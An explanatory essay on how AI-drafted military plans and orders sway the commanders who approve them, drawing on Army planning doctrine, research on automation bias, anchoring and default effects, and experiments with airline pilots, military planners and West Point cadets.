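# How AI-drafted courses of action and orders influence the commanders who approve them

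## What a commander reviews and how a draft can sway the decision

Military headquarters have begun to use artificial intelligence to draft plans and orders. The software is a decision-support system, meaning that it supplies analysis, options or recommendations, which a human commander can approve, change or reject. Defenders of the practice base much of their case on the commander's power to say no, which they argue keeps the decision human. How reassuring that is depends on how strongly the draft shapes what the commander signs. Knowing that a machine produced a plan can lead a commander to approve a bad one or reject a good one.

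AI tools are becoming commonplace in the US armed forces. In August 2026, the Pentagon gave its staff access to a version of ChatGPT for work involving controlled unclassified information, a category that covers sensitive material but not classified war plans (Oliverio, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*, 2026).

A commander of several thousand soldiers has always signed text that somebody else wrote, so part of the question is what changes when a language model (a program that generates text from patterns in its training data) writes it instead of a major.

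### From mission to signed order

US Army units plan with a seven-step method called the military decision-making process. The Department of the Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) describes it in detail. The Army has since moved the process and its order formats into Field Manual 5-0, according to the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*.

Suppose a division orders one of its brigades to seize a bridge in three days. Planning time starts with the first step, receipt of the mission. As a rule, the brigade may use one-third of the available time for its own planning and must leave the rest to its battalions, so the staff has 24 hours to produce an order. The commander gives brief guidance, and the staff sends the battalions a warning order, a short notice of what is coming.

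The staff next conducts mission analysis to work out what the division has asked for. It searches the division's order for specified tasks (those the order states) and implied tasks (those it doesn't state but the brigade will have to do, such as clearing the road to the bridge). It lists constraints, studies the enemy and the ground, and separates facts from assumptions. In Army usage, an assumption is something planners accept as true without proof because they cannot continue planning without it. The Department of the Army cautions that an unstated assumption is often more dangerous than a stated one that proves wrong.

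This step ends with a briefing, after which the commander approves a mission statement and issues an intent. The intent is a few sentences on the purpose of the operation and the situation it should bring about. Brigade commanders write their own, but at higher levels the staff sometimes drafts it for the commander to edit. The commander also tells the staff which kinds of plan to explore and which to skip.

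The staff now develops courses of action (COAs), which are possible plans for the mission that set out who does what, where, when and with which forces. In one COA for the bridge, the force might cross the river upstream and attack the defenders from behind. In another, it might attack straight down the road. Planners assign forces using old ratios, such as three attackers for each defender in a deliberate attack, and they discard any option that fails one of five tests: it must be feasible, worth the resources and risk involved, suited to the problem (which includes being legal and ethical), distinct from the other options, and complete. The commander hears the remaining options and can keep, alter, merge or reject them. If time is very short, the commander may tell the staff to develop only one.

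The staff then wargames the remaining COAs around a map, playing out each one in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. The intelligence officer plays the enemy and tries to win. Each turn covers six to eight hours of a brigade's fight and takes about half an hour to talk through. Planners may discover, for example, that the artillery will be moving when the infantry needs it.

After that the staff prepares a COA comparison, a table or argument that scores several courses of action against criteria and recommends one. The staff should have settled the criteria during mission analysis, before anyone favoured a particular COA. The commander then picks the recommended COA, modifies it, substitutes something else or rejects them all. The staff turns the chosen COA into a draft order, the written instruction to subordinate units before the commander approves it. Planners use their own judgement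 to fill in whatever the wargame left out. The commander reviews the result and signs the base order, but normally does not sign the annexes, though the Department of the Army wants commanders to review those too. A commander may also delegate the approval.

Army trainers who watch divisions in large exercises see a more hurried process than the textbook one. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a paper on large-scale combat operations, describes planning cells that typically go straight from developing a COA to choosing targets, without a wargame. Once the fighting starts, the division also issues changes to its orders daily. A commander may therefore review many small drafts in a row, some of which nobody has tested.

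Even in the textbook process, some decisions are much easier to reverse than others. By the Army's rule of thumb, producing the order takes the last 15 to 20 percent of planning time, which is four or five hours in the bridge example. A commander who rejects every option at the decision briefing sends the staff back to COA development with about that much time left. Approving the recommendation requires no extra planning time. This asymmetry applies equally whether a human staff or a machine wrote the draft.

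### Where software drafts, and what a draft already settles

One of the most detailed public accounts of AI in this process concerns the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, which used language models in a training battle at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026. Three captains on its staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described the work in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. AI tools extracted tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order and drafted the mission analysis. Twelve hours into planning, the lead plans officer put on a headset, stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added detail. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade order in the correct format. The staff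 produced other drafts the same way, including warning orders and timelines. The executive officer also used a tool to generate awkward questions for the staff, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaks through thirty minutes early.

The brigade did not let AI write courses of action, and its members give different reasons. The three captains say that deciding where to mass forces and what risk to run is the commander's responsibility, and that no one may delegate intent, the acceptance of risk or the signing of orders to a machine. Their commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, gave a technical reason. In Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), he told reporters that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". Bell also praised the tools for mission analysis and writing orders, so the headline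 is broader than his remarks. Better models could remove his objection but not the captains'.

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) uses the experimental system COA-GPT as a test case. The system takes in doctrine and mission details, proposes courses of action, and revises them as officers comment in plain language. The US Air Force has also run trials of machine-drafted courses of action. *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how officers at the Army's Command and General Staff College tried language models in the wargame. A related experiment at the college, also reported in Small Wars Journal, found that the models did well in mission analysis at text-heavy work and at filling gaps in a staff's expertise, but that people needed to check their output for realism and graphics. According to War on the Rocks, students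 at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College have done similar work with the planning process that the US services share. Software can therefore draft something at nearly every step before the commander signs, but most of the public evidence comes from exercises in which enthusiasts often report on their own experiments.

It is easy to underrate how much a draft settles before the commander reads it. A commander choosing between an upstream crossing and a road attack will not consider a night landing by helicopter unless someone in the room thinks of it. The draft's assumptions are even harder to notice. If the draft assumes the enemy will not blow up the bridge, every course of action in it carries that risk, and comparing them will not reveal it.

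The choice of criteria and weights can decide the recommendation. In one scoring method from the Army's guide, the best COA on each criterion gets 100 points and the worst gets 0. Suppose an upstream crossing would cause fewer casualties, while a road attack would be faster and simpler. With equal weights, the road attack wins by 200 points to 100. If the weight on casualties is tripled, the upstream crossing wins by 300 to 200, even though nobody has learned anything new about the river or the enemy. When there are only two options, a gap of one casualty also gets the same 100 points as a gap of fifty. The Department of the Army warns of a similar problem with simple ranking, a cruder method in which one gallon of fuel can count as much as one casualty.

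A draft order also sets timings and assigns tasks to units. The start time determines when the artillery must be in place and how long the battalions have to rehearse. Task verbs such as "seize" and "destroy" have set doctrinal meanings, so choosing one over the other commits a battalion to a different fight.

The captains argue in their Modern War Institute article that the tool which wrote up the plans officer's talk preserved the staff's thinking and did not invent the tactical concept. That is probably fair for the broad scheme. But they also report that the brigade's tools produced wrong unit designations, swapped phase lines (the lines on a map that pace an advance), made up names for control measures that the division's order did not contain, and miscalculated movement times by thirty to sixty minutes. These details are part of an order's content, even if they look clerical. Section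 chiefs caught the errors the captains know about. The captains don't say how many there were, and the caught errors don't show how many others got through.

They also write, approvingly, that a staff with a structured draft in front of it behaves fundamentally differently under deadline from a staff staring at empty paragraphs. If so, the draft starts to influence the officers who advise the commander well before the commander sees anything.

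### Trust, first values and effort

Psychologists have names for several ways in which a draft might sway a reader, and writers on military AI often run them together.

Automation bias, which comes from trust, means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Michael Hay, a research psychologist with the US Army, splits the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no prompt. A commission error, which matters most when a commander reviews a draft, is following a machine's wrong recommendation. Hay cites NASA experiments in which flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews made the wrong choice more often than crews with paper checklists, and they talked less among themselves before deciding. The reduced discussion is more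 worrying for a headquarters, because the Fort Polk brigade would have to catch its fabricated control measures through talk among the staff.

Hay also argues that career incentives encourage deference. An officer who follows their own judgement and fails may look negligent, whereas one who followed the software can say that they used the best tool available. This is conjecture, but it describes a way officers could defer to the software without trusting it. Hay acknowledges that nobody yet knows how automation bias will appear in Army units under the stress of combat.

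The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is at least as good as the alternative. A commander who strikes out a good crossing time because "the computer made it up" ends up with a worse order, as does one who approves a bad time.

Anchoring is the pull of a first value or proposal on a later judgement, and it does not depend on trusting the source. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, showed this with a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100. They spun it in front of each participant and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. Then they asked for the participant's own estimate. The people who saw the wheel stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25. For those who saw 65 the median was 45. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the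 effect. A later measure, the anchoring index, divides the gap between the two groups' estimates by the gap between their anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 would mean that the wheel had no effect on the estimates, and an index of 1 would mean that the estimates moved as much as the anchors did. Here they moved a bit over a third as much, even though everyone could see that the wheel's number was irrelevant.

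The 0.36 cannot be assumed to hold in a command post. Most of the participants presumably had little idea of the right answer, while a brigade commander has some feel for how long a river crossing takes. But a crossing time in a draft order looks calculated rather than random, which gives the commander a respectable reason to stay near it. The experiment showed that the pull exists even without trust in the number, but it did not measure how large the pull is for an expert reading a plan.

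The default effect is people's tendency to keep whatever option takes effect if they change nothing. They keep it because changing it takes effort and because they feel some reluctance to disturb what is already there. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.68 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where d is the gap between two groups in standard deviations. By a standard conversion, an option that half of people choose when they have to opt in would be chosen by about 77 percent if it were the default.

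The effect varied considerably across studies. Several found no significant effect, and two found that a default made people less likely to choose that option. Effects were larger in consumer choices and smaller in environmental ones. They were also larger where people read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it, or as the status quo. Effort therefore explains only part of the effect, and the part that comes from implied recommendation overlaps with trust.

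None of this research concerned combat orders, and a draft order is a default only in a loose sense, because no order goes out if the commander does nothing. But when the battalions must have an order tonight, they will get the draft unless someone takes the time to change it.

In the bridge example, any of the three effects can lead the commander to sign the same order, so the signed order alone doesn't show which one was at work. Suppose the draft allows three hours for the crossing, the true figure is five, and the commander doesn't change it. Perhaps the commander believed the software. Perhaps they would have guessed five on their own, but after reading "three" they found three and a half plausible and left the figure as it was. Or they may have doubted the figure but kept it because changing it meant redoing the artillery schedule at two in the morning. An experimenter could distinguish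 these effects by telling some commanders that a junior officer wrote the draft, having others write down their own estimate before they see it, and giving a third group a second complete order that is equally ready to sign.

### Measuring a draft's influence

Three measures recur in what follows, and they answer different questions.

The survival rate is the share of a draft's decisions that remain unchanged in the approved version. If a draft order contains 40 decisions and the commander changes 6, then 34 survive:

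survival rate = 34 / 40 = 85%

The survival rate, the share of drafted decisions that the commander leaves unchanged, depends on what counts as one decision. If a commander changes only which battalion makes the main attack, 39 of 40 decisions may survive, a rate of 97.5 percent, even though the commander has ordered a different battle. Counting unchanged words would be even more misleading. The rate also doesn't distinguish decisions that the commander weighed and kept from those that nobody looked at, and decisions in an annex may well go unread.

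Draft influence is how much more often an option is chosen when the draft proposes it than when there is no draft:

draft influence = (share choosing the option with a draft that proposes it) − (share choosing it with no draft)

In a hypothetical experiment, 200 commanders face the bridge problem separately, and a random half of them get a draft that proposes the upstream crossing. If 70 of the 100 commanders with the draft choose that crossing, and 50 of the 100 without it do too, draft influence is 70 − 50 = 20 percentage points. Without random assignment, the difference might not measure the draft's influence, because the software might propose the crossing only where the ground favours it and any competent commander would choose it anyway. Comparing a machine's draft with a staff officer's draft of the same plan measures only the effect of machine authorship.

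For quantities, such as hours or numbers of troops, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A commander first estimates that the crossing will take 6 hours. The draft gives an estimate of 10, and the commander settles on 7. The weight of advice is (7 − 6) / (10 − 6) = 0.25, so the commander moved a quarter of the way toward the draft's estimate. A value of 0 means the commander kept the first estimate, and 1 means the commander fully adopted the draft's. If the first estimate was already 10, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined, which is appropriate because agreement with the draft doesn't show how much it influenced the commander.

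Calculating weight of advice requires a recorded initial judgement, which a headquarters rarely has. The commander's guidance after mission analysis comes closest, because it sets out the kinds of plan the commander wants before the staff has developed any. However, it seldom specifies timings to the hour, and if AI drafted the mission analysis, the guidance is not quite independent of the software.

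Of the three, the survival rate is the easiest to collect. A headquarters that keeps the draft and the signed order can compute it in an afternoon. Yet a high survival rate alone proves nothing about influence, because the commander may have wanted the same plan all along. In each of these invented cases, 100 commanders receive a draft that proposes the upstream crossing and 80 of them approve it:

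| Case | Choose the crossing with no draft | Choose it with the draft | Survival of that choice | Draft influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crossing is the obvious plan | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 80% | 0 points |
| Few would have thought of it | 30 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 80% | +50 points |
| The draft puts some commanders off | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 80% | −10 points |

The approved orders look identical in all three rows. The rows differ only in the column for commanders without a draft, and ordinary operations do not produce the data for that column. A low survival rate can also mislead, because a commander may rewrite half the tasks in a plan without ever asking why the draft offered two options instead of three.

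A draft can also influence a commander without doing harm. If the crossing is the better plan, the 50 points in the second row are a benefit to the soldiers who carry it out, and the missing 10 in the third are an example of algorithm aversion. Judging whether deference or distrust is undue requires knowing how good the draft was. An experimenter can plant a wrong recommendation and count how many people follow it, then plant a right one and count how many reject it. After a real battle, nobody can test how the other plan would have turned out.

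## Airline pilots who were shown a computer-drafted route

In the early 1990s, researchers at Ohio State University and their colleagues asked airline pilots to replan a flight around thunderstorms. Some pilots drew a new route themselves, while others got a complete one from a computer, and the researchers counted how many accepted it. The computer's route was the best available in one problem and poor in another, so the results bear on both the benefits and the harms of a draft. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) gives the full counts.

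The software dated from the 1990s and had little in common with a language model. It ran on a Macintosh with two colour monitors and searched a map of airways for the shortest path that stayed within set limits on turbulence and rain. It showed the route as a line on a map, with times and fuel figures but no written argument for it. The experiment is still useful because the pilots, like commanders, had to decide whether to adopt a finished plan that they had not made.

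### Three versions of one planning tool

Thirty pilots from eight major airlines took part, and they had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten to each of the tool's three versions. All three displayed current weather and a one-hour forecast, and calculated the arrival time and remaining fuel for any route on the screen.

Pilots in the sketching group built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another. Those in the request group could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The automatic group had both tools, and a computer-drafted route was already on the screen when each problem opened. By default, that route avoided all forecast turbulence and precipitation. The experimenters told these pilots that they could accept the computer's plan, keep the original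 one or develop their own.

Each session lasted three hours, about half of which was training. Every pilot talked aloud while working through the same four problems in the same order.

### A poor draft and a good one

The poor draft came in Case 3, a summer flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Thunderstorms were scattered across the route, some with tops at 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could not climb above 33,000. A pilot could go around them to the east or west. The computer drafted an eastern route that ran between two large, severe storms and very close to the forecast position of an intense one.

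The forecast map showed an open gap between the two storms. The software treated the forecast as certain, so it ignored the chance that the storms would grow and merge, although summer storms in Texas are known to be volatile. The researchers used real weather data and picked this case because of that flaw. The software would propose a more reasonable western route if a pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and light precipitation.

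One of the ten pilots in the sketching group chose the eastern route, compared with three in the request group and four in the automatic group. If the sketching group stands in for people without a draft, draft influence in the automatic group was 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points toward a bad plan.

In case 2, the computer drafted a good route. A solid line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois. The southern storm looked smaller, which made a southern detour attractive, but the southern route had headwinds and the northern route had tailwinds. The computer proposed going north. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. One pilot in the request group also went south. Everyone in the automatic group went north, compared with 60 percent of the sketchers, so draft influence was 40 points toward the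 better plan.

By this measure, the good draft helped slightly more than the bad draft hurt. But eight minutes of flying time matters little compared with the risk of flying between two severe storms, and the researchers chose the mix of problems, so the figures do not show whether such a tool would do more good than harm in daily use.

Three of the sketchers never looked at the wind map, which helps explain why some of them went south. In the request group, only three of ten pilots looked at it, yet nine went north. So at least six pilots took the better route without looking at the winds that made it better, although the computer's time and fuel figures accounted for those winds. A good draft can make up for what people fail to check, but they may get used to leaving the checking to the software.

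The table shows how many pilots out of ten chose the kind of route the computer proposed. Draft influence is measured by comparing the automatic group with the sketching group.

| Problem | The computer's route | Sketching | Request | Automatic | Draft influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Acceptable, but close to a storm | 2 | 9 | 9 | +70 points |
| Case 2 | Best available | 6 | 9 | 10 | +40 points |
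| Case 3 | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 | +30 points |
| Case 4 | Slightly faster, with less margin | 5 | 5 | 7 | +20 points |

The 70-point draft influence in Case 1 depends on what counts as an option. All thirty pilots went north of the storm, so the influence is zero if the option is "go north". But nine of ten pilots in each group with computer-drafted routes took the computer's path, which turned toward the destination close to the storm, while six of the ten who sketched their own routes stayed farther north. A draft can therefore change the safety margin without changing the main decision.

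The pilots showed little undue distrust of the computer's drafts in any of the four problems. Nobody in the automatic group rejected the good draft in Case 2. In Case 4, the computer's draft passed north of a single storm near Dallas, against the pilots' usual rule of flying upwind of thunderstorms. Two pilots in the automatic group went south instead, which took about 2 percent more fuel and three more minutes. The southern route kept them farther from an unpredictable storm, and four of the sketchers, who had no draft to reject, also chose it, so it would be unfair to call the two pilots' choice algorithm aversion.

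All ten pilots in the automatic group accepted the draft in Case 2, but six of ten rejected the one in Case 3.

### How pilots examined alternatives and kept the draft

Most of the four pilots who accepted the eastern route in Case 3 had also considered other routes. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group explored more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five sketchers and three pilots in the request group. This comparison probably overstates how much more the automatic group explored, because its members had an eastern route on the screen from the start and needed to add only one of their own, which nearly all of them did.

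In recordings of the pilots thinking aloud, several members of the automatic group noted the computer's eastern route and then generated a western one. They opened the turbulence display and dropped the western route because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They did not think of a third option, so they went back to the computer's route.

One of these pilots, whom the researchers call A9, compared the eastern route with the original plan before he looked at any weather. He then sketched a western route, rejected it because of the turbulence, and chose the computer's route. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer the western route to the one he had just chosen.

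Layton and colleagues call this way of choosing elimination by aspects, the psychologist Amos Tversky's term for discarding an option because it fails on one criterion, without weighing its faults against those of the other options. In this case the fault may have been fixable. C8, a pilot in the request group, found moderate turbulence near the end of his own western route, raised the altitude of that leg to avoid it, and ended up flying west.

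The turbulence check also favoured the draft, because the computer had built the eastern route to avoid all forecast turbulence and no alternative could beat it on that criterion. The route's weakness was that it left little room if the storms moved, which a display of predicted turbulence doesn't show. A commander could have the same problem when testing alternatives against the criteria the software used to produce its draft.

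Case 1 helps explain why the pilots missed this kind of weakness. The pilots who sketched their own routes had to build them one leg at a time. At one navigation point they had to decide whether to turn toward the destination or continue past the storm, so they zoomed in. They saw that turning early would take the aircraft near the forecast storm, and began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go," one said. Of the 20 pilots with computer-drafted routes, 18 viewed the route on the national map and concluded that it looked fine. They could have zoomed in, but their task didn't require it.

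The researchers admit that they unintentionally made the same mistake as the pilots in the automatic group. Before the experiment, they predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty in the forecast, but they didn't notice that this would matter in Case 1.

Whether a pilot had asked for the draft seems to have mattered little. The request and automatic groups differed by at most one pilot on each of the first three problems and by two on the fourth. The larger gap was between pilots who could get a finished route from the computer and those who had to draw their own. If the same holds in a headquarters, a staff that asks for a draft is not much safer than one that gets it unprompted, though groups of ten are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

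Some pilots who sketched their own routes also chose poor ones. The sketcher who chose the eastern route in Case 3 did so without a suggestion from the computer. He never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. He picked successive navigation points to stay clear of nearby storms and ended up between the two severe ones. He, too, said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Another sketcher went all the way around the eastern side of the weather and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed.

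### Whether "overreliance" explains it

Layton and colleagues reject the explanation that the pilots relied too much on the computer. They call such labels shallow because pilots who took the bad route had often generated and evaluated an alternative, which does not fit blind acceptance, and because designers cannot tell from the label what to change. A more useful explanation for designers is that pilots who do not build the route leg by leg never zoom in on the risky turn.

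The objection is to treating overreliance as the cause. Automation bias still describes the outcome, because four pilots in the automatic group followed a wrong recommendation, and only one of them would have chosen that route at the sketchers' rate.

The researchers have a good case about the cause, at least for pilots like A9. He liked another route better than the computer's, so it is hard to say that he trusted the computer's too much. His behaviour looks more like a default effect, in which he kept the draft because it was the plan left when he stopped looking. If that is common, telling reviewers to be sceptical of the machine would not help much. These reviewers had already looked for an alternative, but they needed to judge the draft as harshly as they judged that alternative.

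Trust could still have played a part. A pilot who trusts the computer may look harder for faults in his own route without saying so, and a pilot who doesn't mention a forecast's uncertainty may still have considered it. The researchers did not test whether pilots would have treated the same route differently if it had come from a human colleague, so the mechanism in Case 3 remains a plausible interpretation of what a few pilots did and said.

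### How much ten pilots per group can show

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same experiment, states in its summary that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one.

If the draft had no effect, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 1 of 10 against 4 of 10 about 30 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p ≈ 0.30). A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the 30-point difference runs from about −8 to +60 points. If the true rates were 10 and 40 percent, the researchers would have needed roughly 32 pilots in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

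The result in Case 2 is a little stronger. The researchers used a chi-square test and reported a significant difference across the three groups (p < 0.044). However, that test is unreliable when counts are small, and only five pilots in the experiment went south. An exact test on the same numbers gives a p-value of about 0.09.

In Case 1, nine of ten pilots in the automatic group took the computer's route, compared with two of ten sketchers. That difference is hard to attribute to chance (Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.005). This is the best statistical evidence in the study, and it strongly supports the claim that a draft can change the plan an expert chooses, but the draft in this case was acceptable. The evidence that a draft leads experts to accept a *bad* plan is weaker, and it depends on Case 3 and on how far one believes the proposed mechanism.

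The fixed order of the problems also makes Case 3 harder to interpret. The automatic group saw the poor draft after the computer had given them two sound ones. This may have raised their trust, in which case the experiment overstates how much a single bad draft would influence someone new to the tool. But a headquarters that adopts a drafting tool would probably also get several good drafts before its first bad one.

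Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between a pilot's performance and the amount or type of flying he had done, but with thirty pilots they could have missed a modest one.

### Dispatchers, soldiers and newer tools

The team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who help plan flights from the ground, and described it in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on the results from both the pilots and the dispatchers. They concluded that a computer's recommendation can significantly affect how people assess the situation and evaluate alternatives if they receive it early in their own thinking. They found that a poor recommendation can strongly influence people toward a poor decision.

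The 1997 paper is also an argument against a common safeguard. Designers know that their software will fail in situations they did not foresee, so they keep a person "in the loop" to make the final decision. If the software's suggestion affects how that person sees the situation, the safeguard is weakest in the situations it is meant for. The experiment with dispatchers extends the evidence to a second profession. But it was otherwise identical, including the tool, so it can't show whether other kinds of bad draft have the same effect.

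In the early 2000s, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder's paper *Weasel* looked for the effect in military planning. Weasel was a program that listed the courses of action an enemy might take, given the planner's assumptions about terrain, forces and enemy behaviour. Eighteen people with US Air Force or Army experience worked on three scenarios, and two evaluators scored their lists of enemy options from 1 to 10. In one scenario, the researchers deliberately omitted from Weasel's list every option in which the enemy defended all the approaches.

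Overall, people produced better lists with Weasel than without it (p = 0.018). The improvement came from those with less than six years' experience, whose scores came close to the experts'. The experts' scores did not change significantly. Average quality did not fall even in the flawed scenario, unlike in the pilots' Case 3.

Some participants did copy the omission, though the paper gives their number as three in one place and five in another. One person made the same mistake working by hand. Three of the five were experts, and the study had only five experts in total. These numbers are too small and inconsistent to show that experts are more vulnerable, but they are no evidence that experience protects against copying. Working by hand before seeing Weasel's list did not prevent it either.

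Hayes and colleagues suggest that the type of flaw matters, and that a single risky plan may be more dangerous than an incomplete list. That seems reasonable, since a planner can add to an incomplete list, whereas the pilots could fix the eastern route only by abandoning it.

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) asked 32 professional pilots to choose an alternate airport when a flight could not reach its destination. One version of their tool recommended up to three airports in an emergency. Another made no recommendations but gave continuous hints about possible problems at nearby airports, starting in normal flight. A third did both, and a baseline version had no AI. The continuous hints let pilots think more about matters the system did not cover, and pilots decided faster when they had both hints and recommendations. This is consistent with Case 1, where the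 sketchers noticed the risk because they were working on the route before a finished one existed. However, the study did not repeat the earlier experiment, because choosing an airport from a short list is a smaller task than reviewing a complete route.

Experts in daily operations sometimes reject most of what a machine proposes. Kwon, in *Aerospace America*, describes a six-month trial at Alaska Airlines that began in mid-2020, in which dispatchers accepted 32 percent of the route suggestions from an AI tool called Flyways. The dispatchers may have distrusted the tool too much, or they may have been right to reject suggestions that ignored something they knew.

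## West Point cadets who received advice after making their own judgement

Nobody could say how many of the routes that Alaska Airlines dispatchers rejected were good, but researchers who write the advice themselves can tell whether rejected advice was right. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave right and wrong advice to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 young adults from the general public. The cadets followed wrong advice from a supposed AI less than half as often as the public did. This result is encouraging about undue deference, but the study's figures for undue distrust are much harder to interpret.

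Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, a task at which real crews have made deadly mistakes both by following a machine and by ignoring one. In Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system twice misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that a human operator had confirmed the engagement in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents. It partly blames rote training and the Army's preference for automatic operation. In 1988 a US Navy cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system showed the airliner climbing, but a crew member kept reporting that it was descending, and an officer passed this on to the captain without glancing at the console in front of him. The 2024 paper also says that Aegis had identified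 a civilian aircraft. That seems wrong, because the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The crew overlooked good data under extreme stress, which is not quite the same as distrusting a machine's advice. Operator error may not fully explain either case, since Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces much of the risk to how the military bought and developed the software.

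### Nine versions of the advice

The director of an international relations course that every cadet must take emailed 529 of its students, and 236 completed the survey in May 2025 in exchange for a tiny course bonus. The public sample came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, in which two of the same researchers had used the same task. To make the groups comparable, Kahn and colleagues kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

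Everyone learned to recognise the aircraft by wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and then five harder ones. They had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft from a partly obscured picture. Some pictures in the harder rounds hid one of the three features completely, so participants could not always work out the right answer.

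Once they had answered, participants read a recommendation from a "team member". The screen reminded them of their own answer and asked for a final one. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants also read that this source had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, or that its testing and training were still under way. Finally, the recommendation was either right or wrong. That gives eight combinations:

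2 sources × 2 levels of testing × 2 (right or wrong) = 8

In the ninth condition, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

The advice was randomly right or wrong, regardless of its source. The "extensively tested" AI and the half-trained analyst were therefore each wrong about half the time. Because there were only two possible answers, their advice was no better than a coin toss. Participants couldn't discover this, because they got feedback only in the practice rounds.

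### How often wrong advice changed an answer

The researchers counted mistakes only in the easier rounds in which the advice came from the AI, because participants could check that advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 20 of 516 such rounds (3.9 percent), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent) for members of the public.

Those totals seem to include the rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could make this mistake. Four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each should produce about 524 rounds with AI advice, right and wrong together. Kahn and colleagues fitted a statistical model to only the rounds with wrong advice and estimated the rate at 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

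The two sets of results are consistent. If half of the rounds had wrong advice, the cadets made 20 mistakes in about 258 such rounds (7.8 percent), and the public made 143 in about 796 (18.0 percent). The higher rates matter more because they measure how often a wrong recommendation led to a mistake.

| What the figure measures | Rounds it is a share of | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice | Easier rounds with any AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
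| Switched to wrong AI advice (modelled) | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice | Easier rounds with any AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Participants answered before they saw the advice, so their first answers show what they would have chosen without it. If almost nobody switched away from the answer it recommended, the advice raised the share choosing the wrong answer by about 8 percentage points among cadets and 18 among the public.

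The gap between the groups is probably real. Comparing 3.9 with 9.0 percent directly overstates the certainty of the result, because it treats every round as independent even though each person contributed several. The difference remains in the model, which accounts for the repeated rounds (p ≈ 0.01).

It is less clear that the gap reflects a healthier attitude to machines. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. People who guess have little reason to defend their answers. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, which did not predict who followed wrong advice. But five rounds are a coarse measure of skill, so the cadets may have resisted bad advice partly because they could tell what kind of aircraft they were looking at.

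### Most of the "rejections" were probably agreement

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of the analysed rounds, and the public did so in 45.1 percent. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice.

The researchers' count of 229 rejections of correct advice is not believable. About 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds should have had correct advice, so the cadets would have had to get the aircraft wrong and then stick to their mistake in 89 percent of the rounds where the AI was right. These same cadets scored 77 percent in practice. The researchers define following advice as switching to it, so they seem to have counted cadets who had already given the correct answer, and agreed with the AI, as rejecting its advice.

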